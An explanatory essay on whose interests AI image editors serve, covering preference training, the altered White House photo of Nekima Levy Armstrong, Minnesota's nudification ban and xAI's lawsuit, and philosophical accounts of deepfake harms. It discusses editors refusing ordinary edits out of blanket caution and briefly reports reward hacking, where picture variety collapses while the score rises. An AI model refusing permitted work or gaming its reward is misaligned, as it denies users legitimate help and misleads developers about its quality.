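# Whose interests an AI image editor should serve when its edits affect other people

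## How image editors learn from human ratings, and whom their edits affect

An AI image editor takes a picture and a written instruction, such as "remove the car on the left", and returns a changed picture. Developers first train the editor on large collections of pictures. Many then adjust it so that its edits score well with human raters, who judge whether an edit carries out the instruction and how good the result looks. The raters stand in for the user, the person who gives the instruction. But an edit can also humiliate someone else shown in the picture or mislead people who later see it, and these people have no say in the ratings. People disagree about whose interests the editor should serve in such cases. Part of the disagreement is moral, and part depends on facts about what users ask for, what editors can recognise and what viewers notice.

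### What an instruction-following editor does

Early AI editing methods needed two captions, one for the original picture and one for the picture the user wanted. *HIVE* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a dog is playing a ball" and "a cat is playing a ball". An instruction-following editor needs only "change the dog to a cat".

Most current editors start from random noise and turn it into a picture in a series of small steps, each guided by the source picture and the instruction. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model that receives the source picture in two forms. A summary of what the picture shows helps the model follow the instruction, and a compressed encoding of its pixels helps keep everything else the same. An edited photograph therefore keeps the original's street, light and faces, so any false detail appears among true ones.

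Each run starts from different noise, so the same request produces a somewhat different edit every time. Preference training, which adjusts the editor towards higher scores, depends on that variety.

### Preference training, step by step

An editor's early training teaches it to reproduce example pictures. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this goal does not directly capture what people like in a picture. Developers therefore collect human judgements.

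To collect human ratings, teams first generate several candidate edits for one request. For *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used six editors to produce twelve candidates for each of 9,557 requests, then had trained annotators score seven of the twelve. Other teams ask annotators to rank the edits, or to pick the best and worst of a batch. A ranking can be split into pairs of the form "edit A beats edit B". If one edit comes first, two tie for second and two tie for last, the ranking gives eight such pairs.

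People cannot judge every edit that training produces, so the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes the source picture, the instruction and the edited picture and returns a score. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for language models and which Zhang and colleagues applied to edited pictures:

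$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the request (the source picture and the instruction); $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two candidate edits; $r(x,y)$ is the score of edit $y$ for that request; $e$ is the constant 2.718…; and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Two edits with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An edit that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. To train the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices.

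The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one request changes neither the predicted choices nor the model that training would ideally arrive at. Comparisons between two edits of the same photograph can therefore show which edit is better, but not whether anyone should have made either. If both edits undress a stranger, the rater can only pick the more skilful one, unless the developer also offers a refusal or the untouched picture and tells raters that they may prefer it.

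Some developers ask raters for absolute scores instead of comparisons. Xu and colleagues tried both on pictures generated from text and got better-looking results from absolute scores. Raters could in principle use such a scale to record that a request deserved no edit, but only if the instructions told them to do so. *HP-Edit* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a 0 to an edit that ignores the instruction, so a picture returned unchanged would get the lowest possible score.

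With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the editor against it. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the editor in training, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities with which it returns each possible edit for request $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training requests. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, first over the edits that the editor produces for one request and then over requests. As before, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the editor before this stage, which the developer keeps fixed. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new editor's probabilities have moved from the old one's. It is zero when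 the two are identical and grows as they become more different. Training aims to maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the old editor, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the training does:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\pi^{*}$ is the ideal trained editor, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each edit's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. When $\beta$ is 1, scoring one point higher than a rival edit multiplies an edit's odds against that rival by about 2.7. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the same lead multiplies them by about 7.4.

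The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on pictures like those the raters judged. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the penalty was removed while training an image generator on a human-preference score, the variety of the pictures collapsed. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the score rises while something the developer cares about gets worse. The penalty does not specifically protect third parties. It keeps the editor close to its starting point, so if the starting editor would readily put a stranger in swimwear, the penalty tends to preserve that behavior.

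Most current work uses one of two methods to pursue this objective. Direct preference optimisation trains the editor on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model, to make preferred edits more probable and rejected ones less so. In group-relative reinforcement learning, the editor produces a batch of new edits for each request, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes edits that score above the batch's average more probable and those below it less so.

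The method works well for the qualities that developers put into the score. Xu and colleagues trained their editor on two rewards, one for following the instruction and one for keeping faces recognisable. Its editing rating in a public arena, where users vote between anonymous pictures, rose from 1256 to 1349. On the Elo scale, that gap means the trained version would win about 63 of 100 votes against its predecessor. *PreserveReward* (November 2026) adds a reward model for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The larger version of this model agreed with human preferences on 84.7 percent of pairs in one benchmark, and training a newer Qwen editor with it raised the editor's score on another benchmark from 3.67 to 4.07.

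The face reward is the only part of Xu and colleagues' editing score that concerns the person in the picture. It measures likeness, so a demeaning picture of someone scores higher the more it looks like them. The full score is a weighted sum of several rewards, so in principle the developers could add a term for somebody other than the user, if they could say what it should measure and how much it should count.

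### The people an edit affects

Every edit involves a provider as well as a user. The provider is the company or group that trains and runs the editor, writes the raters' guidelines, and decides what the system will refuse. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a study of deployed editors, therefore treats an editor as a whole system that either returns an edited picture or declines, and the refusal may come from a safety filter.

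The depicted person is an identifiable real person in the picture, who may be the user. The audience is everyone who later sees the edited picture and may take it for a record of what happened. Third parties are the people whom an edit affects, other than the user and the provider. They include the audience and any depicted person who is not the user.

Reward models for image editing usually leave out third parties. They receive the source picture, the instruction and the edit, which do not establish who the person in the picture is, whether that person consented, or where the result will appear. Zhang and colleagues described their goal as capturing "the underlying user preferences". *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) acknowledges that better reward models may also improve systems that people could misuse for misleading edits and identity manipulation, but adds that these risks come from editing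 technology in general and not from the reward model alone. That is fair, since a reward model does not edit images, but it does determine which edits the training treats as good.

### One photograph, four requests

Suppose a user has a photograph of a colleague at a street protest. The colleague looks calm, and a bystander is visible at the edge of the frame. The user considers four requests: correct the exposure, remove the bystander, make the colleague appear to weep, and put the colleague in swimwear.

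Correcting the exposure is a tonal adjustment, which changes brightness, contrast or colour but not what the picture shows. It normally harms nobody. The other three requests are content changes, which add, remove or alter people, objects, expressions or events.

Image editors routinely remove things from pictures, and removal is one of the eight tasks on which Li and colleagues trained theirs. Whether removing the bystander matters depends on how the picture is later used, but the editor receives the same photograph and the same words either way. If the colleague hangs a framed print on the wall, the missing figure misleads nobody about anything they care about, and the bystander might well be glad to be left out. If someone later uses the picture as evidence of who attended the protest, the same edit falsifies that evidence.

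The weeping request closely resembles a real case from January 2026, when the White House posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong that had been altered to show her in tears. Federal agents had arrested Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, over a protest in a Minnesota church. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that the homeland security secretary's account had posted the same image with a neutral expression, and that Levy Armstrong never appears to cry in her husband's video of the arrest, which is more than seven minutes long. The White House post did not disclose the alteration, according to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026).

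That edit showed the woman, without her agreement, as broken by her arrest, and it misled viewers about how she had behaved. These two wrongs are distinct, as the example of the colleague's photograph shows, but they are easy to confuse here because they occurred together.

Suppose the colleague agrees to have tears added to the picture, perhaps believing that a weeping protester will win sympathy for the cause, and the user posts it without comment. The colleague has no complaint, but viewers will wrongly think that something at the protest made a person cry. The colleague's agreement cannot excuse deceiving the viewers, because the colleague has no authority to agree on their behalf.

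Printing "AI-edited" in large letters across the swimwear picture would prevent deception, but it would not remove the wrong done to the colleague, who did not know about the request. No viewer who read the label would believe that the colleague went to a protest in swimwear, but the colleague would still have to work among people who had seen the picture. If the edit sexualises the colleague, it is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexualised pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement. Users of the social network X made requests of this kind to its chatbot, Grok, in early 2026.

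So consent addresses the depicted person's complaint, disclosure addresses the audience's, and neither can replace the other. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) lists deceptive edits and the non-consensual manipulation of identities as separate risks, and it calls for explicit consent from identifiable people in portrait editing. That rule would block the swimwear edit but allow the tears that the depicted person agreed to.

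The distinction also shows how little the White House's defence achieved. After the criticism, a communications official wrote that the "memes will continue". A Republican consultant interviewed in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) expected people who spend their lives online to recognise a meme at once, but thought their grandparents might not. In that case, the edit would have deceived only some viewers. Even if every viewer had got the joke, it would still have been made at Levy Armstrong's expense and without her agreement.

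There are four main positions on whose interests the editor should serve. The first treats the editor as a tool that should carry out the user's lawful requests well, and holds whoever makes or publishes a harmful picture responsible for it. The second puts the depicted person first: nobody may use an editor to degrade or sexualise an identifiable person without that person's agreement, however much the user wants the picture. The third puts the audience first: an editor should not make realistic changes to a picture's content that viewers will mistake for a record of what happened, at least not without a mark that tells them otherwise. The fourth gives no party priority in advance and would train the editor on a weighted sum of the interests of the user, the depicted person and the audience, so that a large benefit to one can outweigh a small harm to another.

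## The case for serving the user

OpenAI moved towards the first of these positions in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), who led the company's work on how its models behave, described the generator's rules as a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm.

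Jang wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, because staff cannot foresee what people will do with a new tool. After each launch, they discovered uses they had never thought of, some of them obvious in hindsight. OpenAI's staff still chose tighter restrictions wherever people under 18 were involved, and they were working on ways to refuse hateful uses of a swastika without refusing educational ones. Jang's argument therefore works better as a rule for cases of doubt than as an objection to all staff judgement: if staff dislike a request but cannot name the harm it would do, the user should get the picture.

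Jang also objected to how developers compare benefits with harms. Staff would catch themselves asking whether the world needed better memes when people could use the same memes to hurt someone. Jang thought that by asking this, they were requiring small everyday pleasures to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. They were also ignoring what users lose from refusals, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees the pictures that users gave up on.

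This argument works well against blocking a whole class of edits because of a harm someone has only imagined. It is weaker once the harm has happened, as it did on X in early 2026. Some harms are also as hard for a provider to see as the lost benefits. Jang expected OpenAI to correct its policies through feedback after launch, but most feedback comes from users. A person whose picture someone else edited may not know the edit exists, let alone which company's system made it.

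Earlier versions of the system had refused requests such as "make this person heavier" or "make this person's eyes look more Asian". Jang's most unusual argument is that these refusals unintentionally implied that the features were offensive. That implication does harm, though mostly to people who are heavy or Asian and not to the user. It also depends on the reason for the refusal. An editor that declined to reshape anybody's body without that person's agreement would refuse "thinner" as readily as "heavier", so its refusals would imply nothing about either.

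### The opt-out list

OpenAI made a limited concession to the person in the picture when it set its policy on public figures. It did not want to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment, so it created an opt-out list open to anyone its models could depict.

A provider that keeps an opt-out list lets the people on it block edits to pictures of themselves, however harmless the request, without having to show that the result would defame or humiliate them. No maker of darkroom equipment ever offered the public such a veto. By offering one, the provider accepts that the depicted person has a claim against the provider itself, as well as against whoever publishes the picture.

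In practice the claim is weak, because anyone who hasn't joined the list is assumed to have agreed. Nekima Levy Armstrong had no particular reason to join such a list before the White House posted its altered picture of her. The list also suits an image generator better than an editor. Somebody who asks for a new picture of a senator usually types the senator's name, which software can look up, but somebody who uploads a photograph of a colleague may not type a name. The provider would therefore have to compare every uploaded face with the faces of people who had opted out, and those people would first have to hand over their own photographs. One reader asked under the essay what Jang thought of opt-outs for "normal" figures, the people for whom a list works worst.

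### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A lawsuit in Minnesota has since forced both sides to spell out how far an editor should go in serving its user. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" a picture with it, or doing so on the user's behalf. To nudify means to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual.

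The state's list of intimate parts comes from its sexual-assault code and includes the breast, the buttocks and the inner thigh, so the swimwear edit of the colleague at the protest would probably count. The law exempts services that require a user's own technical or artistic skill. It has no exception for edits the depicted person agreed to, and it applies whether or not the provider knew what the user was doing. The depicted person can sue for up to three times the actual damage, plus punitive damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

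Minnesota legislators passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

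The courts have so far said little about that argument. On July 31 the district judge refused emergency relief because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask for it (Frank, 2026, *Order*). In August the US Justice Department filed a statement that took no side on whether to suspend the law, but warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused a preliminary injunction, again citing the delay and finding that the balance of harms favoured the state. This ruling left the constitutional question open, and xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*).

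On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS report relayed by Bot Mutiny (*Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Neither side can yet claim that a court has accepted its view of free speech.

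### Is the editor only a tool?

Photographers retouched pictures in darkrooms for more than a century, and Photoshop later let anyone with a computer do the same. Nobody expected the maker of an enlarger to ask what a print was for. If a picture defamed someone, the blame fell on the person who made and circulated it, since that person had chosen its purpose. On this view, an AI editor is a more capable tool of the same kind, so the blame for a harmful edit belongs to the user.

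xAI describes Grok Imagine, its picture and video generator, in these terms, as a tool for making images "that users create". It has also acted on the view by suing users whom it accuses of evading its blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent. In an interview for MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), a critic of an earlier Minnesota law on election deepfakes separated holding an individual to account for a deepfake from holding the platform to account. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained the danger to Fortune: a platform that faces penalties has an incentive to take down anything that might be a deepfake.

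The comparison with a darkroom has an obvious weakness, because someone working in a darkroom does the work themselves. A user who asks an AI editor to put a colleague in swimwear only types a few words, and the system generates the body, the skin and the matching shadows. It does this well because the provider trained it to. Using the editor is therefore more like hiring a retoucher than buying an enlarger. If a retoucher altered a photo to undress a stranger for a paying client, most people would blame the retoucher as well as the client.

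Defenders reply first that skill is a strange basis for liability. Reason's *Minnesota 'Acting as a Ministry of Truth' With Anti-Deep Fake Law* (2024) raised this objection to the election law, which restricted impersonation by technical means but allowed it when it came from human ability. Such a rule favours people who can draw. It also does little for the depicted person, since a convincing fake is just as humiliating whether it took an evening of expert work or ten seconds. The second reply is that technical means and human ability are hard to separate. Minnesota gave Photoshop as an example of a lawful alternative, but since 2023 Photoshop has been able to fill in parts of a picture from a typed description.

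In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office stressed that Grok Imagine requires no money, skill or special software and returns its result in seconds. If ease of use is the concern, skill matters because the need for it used to keep most people from making these pictures. This seems to explain why the problem grew, but it does not show that the skilled forger deserves better treatment.

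The second reply is that a retoucher can question a client, whereas a provider receives a huge number of requests and sees only a photograph and a sentence. This is a good excuse when a user removes a bystander, since the provider knows no more about how the picture will be used than the maker of an enlarger would. It is a weaker one when a user asks for swimwear or nudity, because the provider can often tell from the request that the edit sexualises a real person, even if it cannot tell whether that person agreed. Minnesota pointed out that xAI had itself counted 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children in 2026. The company had also said that it could switch the nudifying feature off selectively, whereas a manufacturer of enlargers could neither track misuse nor switch off a feature.

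The comparison is weaker still when the company that makes the picture also publishes it. Testimony to Minnesota's legislators described an editing tool that let people alter a picture and post it to a social network with one click. If responsibility belongs to whoever publishes, a company that makes the picture and also runs the site cannot simply assign that responsibility to someone else. Kristian Stout, quoted in International Center for Law & Economics' *Minnesota's Deepfake Crackdown Foreshadows Legal Clashes*, gives the usual reply that courts have held for nearly thirty years that platforms are not liable for their users' speech. Those rulings rest on Section 230, a federal statute that protects a site from liability for material someone else provided, and Minnesota's law does not change it. A picture that the site's own model has just produced fits that description less well than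 a photograph that a user uploaded, although the user did ask for the picture.

In court, Minnesota turned the tool argument against xAI. It argued that if Grok Imagine is a tool, banning one of its functions regulates conduct, and xAI has no speech of its own at stake. It also argued that xAI could not speak for its users, since it forbids them to make the pictures in question. The first argument goes too far, because a ban on printing presses would restrict what people could print even though a press itself expresses nothing. The second is more awkward for xAI, which has to defend its users' freedom to make pictures while suing some of them over pictures they made.

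### Leaving it to the person who publishes

Holding the user responsible works only if somebody can find the user. Jessica Guistolise told Minnesota legislators that a friend of more than twenty years had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images of her, and had done the same to more than eighty other women. Those women knew who he was, but according to testimony that the state cited, more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. Another woman, Mallory Jones, did not learn for over seven months that a man had been posting fake sexual pictures of her, with her name, on several pornography sites.

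The older laws help only if someone finds the image and identifies who made it, and a court can reach that person. Minnesota compared relying on those laws to setting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. It cited the Supreme Court's 2005 Grokster decision, which concerned software for sharing music and films. The Court said in that case that when huge numbers of people use a service to break the law, going after the distributor may be the only practical remedy.

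Defenders of user freedom can cite the same case. The Court held Grokster's distributors liable because they set out to encourage copyright infringement, not just because their software made it possible. By that standard, a company that advertises an app for undressing women is responsible for what its customers do with it. The same reasoning does not apply to a company that offers a general-purpose editor, forbids such edits and makes a real effort to stop them.

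### Satire of people who would rather not be mocked

Political satire depends on unflattering pictures of people who never agreed to them. If every edit required the subject's consent, presidents could veto caricatures of themselves. The magazine Reason points out that the First Amendment protects parody of candidates and even lies about them. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objects that many deepfake laws are vague or broad enough to cover protected expression.

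xAI tested the Minnesota law with examples. One, reported by Gizmodo, was a generated picture of the Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker and the former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. Another showed a politician as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota responded in two ways. It said that a satirist could still make the strongman picture without an automatic tool, and it said that the law exempts parody anyway, because no reasonable person takes parody as fact.

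These answers are hard to reconcile. If the law exempted the picture, the satirist would not need another tool. The statute's test is whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene. Viewers would not believe that Pritzker had taken up sumo, but they might well believe that a realistic bare chest was his. Stout said of the earlier election law that the line between satire and deception "is impossible to draw in advance", so speakers will censor themselves, and the same worry applies to this statute.

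Satire is a good reason not to require the subject's consent for every edit, and a fairly good reason to think Minnesota drafted its law too broadly. It gives much less support to an editor that does whatever the user asks. Very little satire requires a convincing nude of its target. The powerful also use mockery, as when a government used its picture of Levy Armstrong to ridicule a woman it had just arrested. A provider that wanted to permit jokes about governors but stop jokes like that one would have to judge who is powerful and who is not, which Jang did not want OpenAI's staff to do. The opt-out list avoids that judgment, but it also lets governors opt out of being joked about.

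### A person's own pictures

The user's claim is strongest when nobody else is involved. People have long cropped and arranged their family photographs, and a couple who remove a stranger from a wedding picture may bring it closer to the day as they remember it. On this view, a family album exists to help its owners remember and does not have to serve as evidence for anyone. xAI listed restoring family photographs among the ordinary uses of its product, and Minnesota replied that its law does not cover them.

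The argument for serving the user is strongest while the picture stays with people who remember the occasion and know about the edit, and it weakens as the picture spreads beyond them. A father who edits his former wife out of a holiday photograph may be shaping his own memories, but his children were on that holiday too, and his grandchildren will have only the picture to go by.

Sometimes the user is also the person depicted. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator whom Mike Masnick quotes in Masnick and Moody's *Nudification stories*, pointed out that the Minnesota law would forbid Grok to change her sundress into a bikini at her own request. Neither Tewson nor Masnick admires Musk. Gizmodo reports that xAI's lawyer made the same complaint at the August hearing, saying that the state would punish the company "for allowing a user to nudify themselves".

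Minnesota's answer was that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. That also covers a picture in a bikini, but a camera cannot show a woman considering breast reconstruction roughly how she would look afterwards. The answer also implies that a picture is harmless when its subject wants it, which makes consent the natural place to draw the line. However, the provider cannot tell from an uploaded photograph whether its subject is the person using the editor.

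### What a provider should have to know

xAI does not argue that providers should carry out every request. It says that its own rules forbid sexualised images of real people without their consent, and it accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading them. In a later filing that Masnick quotes, the company listed what it thinks the law lacks: a requirement that the subject did not consent, a requirement that the provider knew, a requirement that somebody shared the picture, a safe harbour for providers that police misuse, and exemptions for art, politics and medicine. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's law against sharing intimate pictures without consent, partly because that law contained several of these limits.

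The law's lack of a knowledge requirement matters most to a provider. Suppose that an editor's users make a million attempts to create images the law covers, and the provider's filter stops all but one in ten thousand. The hundred that get through could still cost up to $50 million in penalties. A careful provider would therefore block anything that looked remotely similar, including swimwear, medical illustrations and shirtless politicians. The penalties thus create a financial reason for the over-refusal that Jang complains about.

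A rule that punished only providers who knew about a particular picture would create the opposite incentive, since a company could protect itself by not looking. Minnesota accused xAI of wanting to do this. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before it is liable. The safe harbour on xAI's own list might avoid both problems by protecting providers that check for abuse and act on what they find, but a provider that accepts this duty is no longer serving only the user.

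## The case for the person depicted

A provider that polices misuse protects people other than the user, most obviously the person in the picture. Those who put this person's interests first argue that identifiable people have a claim over how others alter their likeness, regardless of who took the photograph or owns the file. On this view, a user who photographed a colleague at a protest may print, crop or delete the picture, but owning it does not entitle the user to edit the colleague into swimwear.

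Most of the philosophical work behind this view concerns deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, recordings or pictures of real people made with machine learning. Philosophers who agree that many deepfakes wrong the people they depict disagree about why. The reason matters for an image editor because some of the proposed wrongs occur as soon as the editor makes a picture, while others occur only once somebody sees it.

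### A right over one's own face

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter defends a right to digital self-representation. Under this right, nobody may use data representing a person's face or voice to make highly realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to. The right does not give people full control over how others describe or portray them.

The argument starts from Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means to our own ends. Someone who edits an unwilling colleague into a sex scene violates this principle, but so does someone who lies to the colleague to borrow money, so the principle alone does not explain what is special about a face. De Ruiter therefore adds the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people are their bodies more than they have them. Others recognise us by our faces and voices and respond to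 what they see and hear, and our sense of who we are depends partly on those responses. A realistic fake interferes with this process because people respond to a face doing things that its owner never chose. One woman whose face appeared in a fake sex video described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!"

De Ruiter judges a particular deepfake by whether the person depicted would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping does badly on the first two criteria, and the official's defense of it as a meme does not make the intent behind it look any better.

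Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, objects that an argument about social identity explains why spreading a fake is wrong but not why making one is. If a user makes a sexual picture of a colleague and never shows it to anyone, nobody treats the colleague any differently. De Ruiter can reply that the maker still disregards the colleague's will, which is wrong even if nobody else sees the picture. That reply works, but it relies on the Kantian half of the argument, which did not explain what was special about a face.

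### Being made to answer

Rini and Cohen's *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) examines what deepfakes do to the people they depict. One harm is what they call virtual domination, as when members of online forums ordered fake videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts. Rini and Cohen point out that the women in deepfakes have not consented, so the long disagreement among feminists about whether pornography degrades women when the performers consent has no bearing on these videos.

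Rini and Cohen also describe an "illocutionary" harm, the harm of being forced to say something. According to a legend that they think is almost certainly false, Lyndon Johnson once told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. Nobody would believe it, but the opponent would have to deny it. A convincing video would make this tactic much more effective. Even if everyone knew the video was fake, journalists would keep alluding to it until the candidate called a press conference. Rini and Cohen build on the philosopher Rachel McKinney's work on extracted speech, such as a confession that police pressure an innocent suspect into making. They argue that the candidate is harmed as a speaker even if the denial succeeds.

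A label protects the depicted person poorly because it doesn't prevent this harm. Someone who knew that the White House had altered its picture could still ask Levy Armstrong whether she had cried. A fake can do the same harm when its message is true. If somebody faked a video of a closeted gay actor coming out, the actor would have to confirm the news or lie about it.

The most speculative harm Rini and Cohen describe involves showing fakes to the person depicted. In one experiment they cite, people who saw doctored video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many of them made up reasons for having cheated. Rini and Cohen imagine someone repeatedly showing a victim slightly altered recordings until the victim stops trusting their own memory. An image editor suits this kind of abuse because it can change one detail of a family photograph and leave the rest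 alone.

The obvious objection is that rumours, forged letters and edited tapes could already do all this. Rini and Cohen accept that deepfakes have introduced no new kind of harm in the cases of lost reputation and forced speech. But they reply that such attacks used to take skill, and now a jealous co-worker or a bored teenager can manage one. This is a good reason to restrict image editors, because their providers are making the attacks easier. However, most of these harms still depend on somebody seeing the picture.

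### A picture that nobody else sees

The philosopher Carl Öhman devised a case to test whether it matters if anyone else sees a sexual deepfake. As Kirkpatrick retells it, someone uses public photographs of a person to make one, with technology that guarantees that the person will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the result. Öhman expected most people to think that the maker had still done something wrong. Yet most people see nothing wrong with a private sexual fantasy, and it is hard to say how the deepfake differs from a vivid fantasy.

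Öhman judges the practice of making sexual deepfakes as a whole. Men make most of them, mostly of women, and the practice helps to degrade women as a group. A single hidden picture is part of a practice much worse than fantasising, even if the picture on its own may be no worse than a fantasy.

Kirkpatrick objects that most people would also think a hidden sexual deepfake wrongs a rich, white, heterosexual man, although the practice does not oppress men like him. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, points out that an argument about women in general gives the woman in the picture no complaint of her own, which is a problem if the aim is to protect her. A defender of Öhman could reply that we formed our reactions in a world where such pictures get out and humiliate people, and that we cannot switch those reactions off just because a philosopher stipulates perfect secrecy.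 This is fair, but it casts doubt on our reaction to the original case too. Story and Jenkins, two philosophers whom Kirkpatrick quotes, share that doubt and find it "not obvious" that someone who makes such a picture and takes care to keep it private does anything inherently wrong.

Kirkpatrick thinks people can wrong each other without doing any harm. A trespasser who crosses your land and damages nothing has still wronged you, because you have the right to decide who crosses it. Suppose you owe somebody £50 and intend to pay, but they steal your chequebook and forge a cheque for exactly £50. They get only what you owed them, but they have still usurped your authority to make the payment. Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake usurps a person's authority in the same way, by using their face and voice to create a performance that was theirs to give or withhold.

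This account has to explain why we may paint people without asking them. Kirkpatrick answers that painters interpret the subject through their own skill, whereas the software processes the subject's features to simulate their presence. A fantasy stays in the head and produces no object. The distinction from fantasy is clear enough, but the distinction from painting has the same weakness as Minnesota's exemption for skilled users. A colleague would have as much reason to object to a photorealistic nude painted by hand as to one made with software. Kirkpatrick also denies that the difference is whether viewers are fooled, so it must be how the picture was made, and it is not obvious why the colleague should care about that.

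Kirkpatrick concedes that people who see nothing wrong with the hidden picture have reached a stalemate with those who do. Benn's argument relies less on the hidden case. Consenting to sex is different from consenting to a film of it, which is why a hidden camera in a holiday rental wrongs the couple it films having sex. Making a sexual image therefore needs its own consent. Benn holds that a deepfake is still an image of someone, and that either looking like them or deriving from a photograph of them can be enough to make it one. A user who adds sexual content to an innocent photograph needs consent at that point, even if the original was public, and blurring the face afterwards would not remove that need.

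The connection between an image and the person whose photograph was used to make it can be too weak to matter. Benn accepts that using one pixel of somebody's photograph to set a skin colour probably requires nobody's permission, but leaves open where the line falls. That uncertainty is tolerable for an image editor because it is meant to keep most of the source picture intact.

A provider does not have to resolve the stalemate, because no real editor satisfies Öhman's conditions. The user receives a file that can be copied, stolen or posted in a moment of anger. Also, if the picture really is no more than a fantasy, the user loses very little when the editor refuses, since they can still imagine it.

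### How people judge making and sharing

Surveys can show whether a user may reasonably assume that the person in a photograph would not mind, though they cannot settle whether a hidden picture wrongs anyone. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that somebody had made a deepfake of them. In some versions, a friend or a stranger used AI to make a video of the respondent dancing, then sent it to a group chat or posted it publicly. Others showed a sexual act.

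Respondents to *Violation of my body* strongly opposed making such videos without consent, even if nobody shared them. They opposed sharing them even more, especially when the videos were sexual. Some were more accepting of people who only sought them out. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender, their relationship to the maker and their views on sexual consent, according to a summary in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). The sample was small, the situations were hypothetical, and the study concerned videos, not edited photographs.

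*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. An earlier summary of the survey, *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024), reports that people in every country, particularly women, considered this imagery harmful. About 2.2 percent of respondents (roughly 350 people) said they had been victims, and 1.8 percent (roughly 290) admitted to making it, sharing it or similar behaviour. The first figure is probably too low, because people cannot report images they don't know exist, and the second depends on people admitting to something shameful.

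Men were more likely than women to watch such material, to make or spread it, and to say they had been victims. They were less likely to think it deserved criminal punishment. Umbach and colleagues also found victims and perpetrators in countries that already had specific laws, and concluded that the laws do not deter people well enough. That may be right, but this finding does not show how many more offenders there would have been without the laws.

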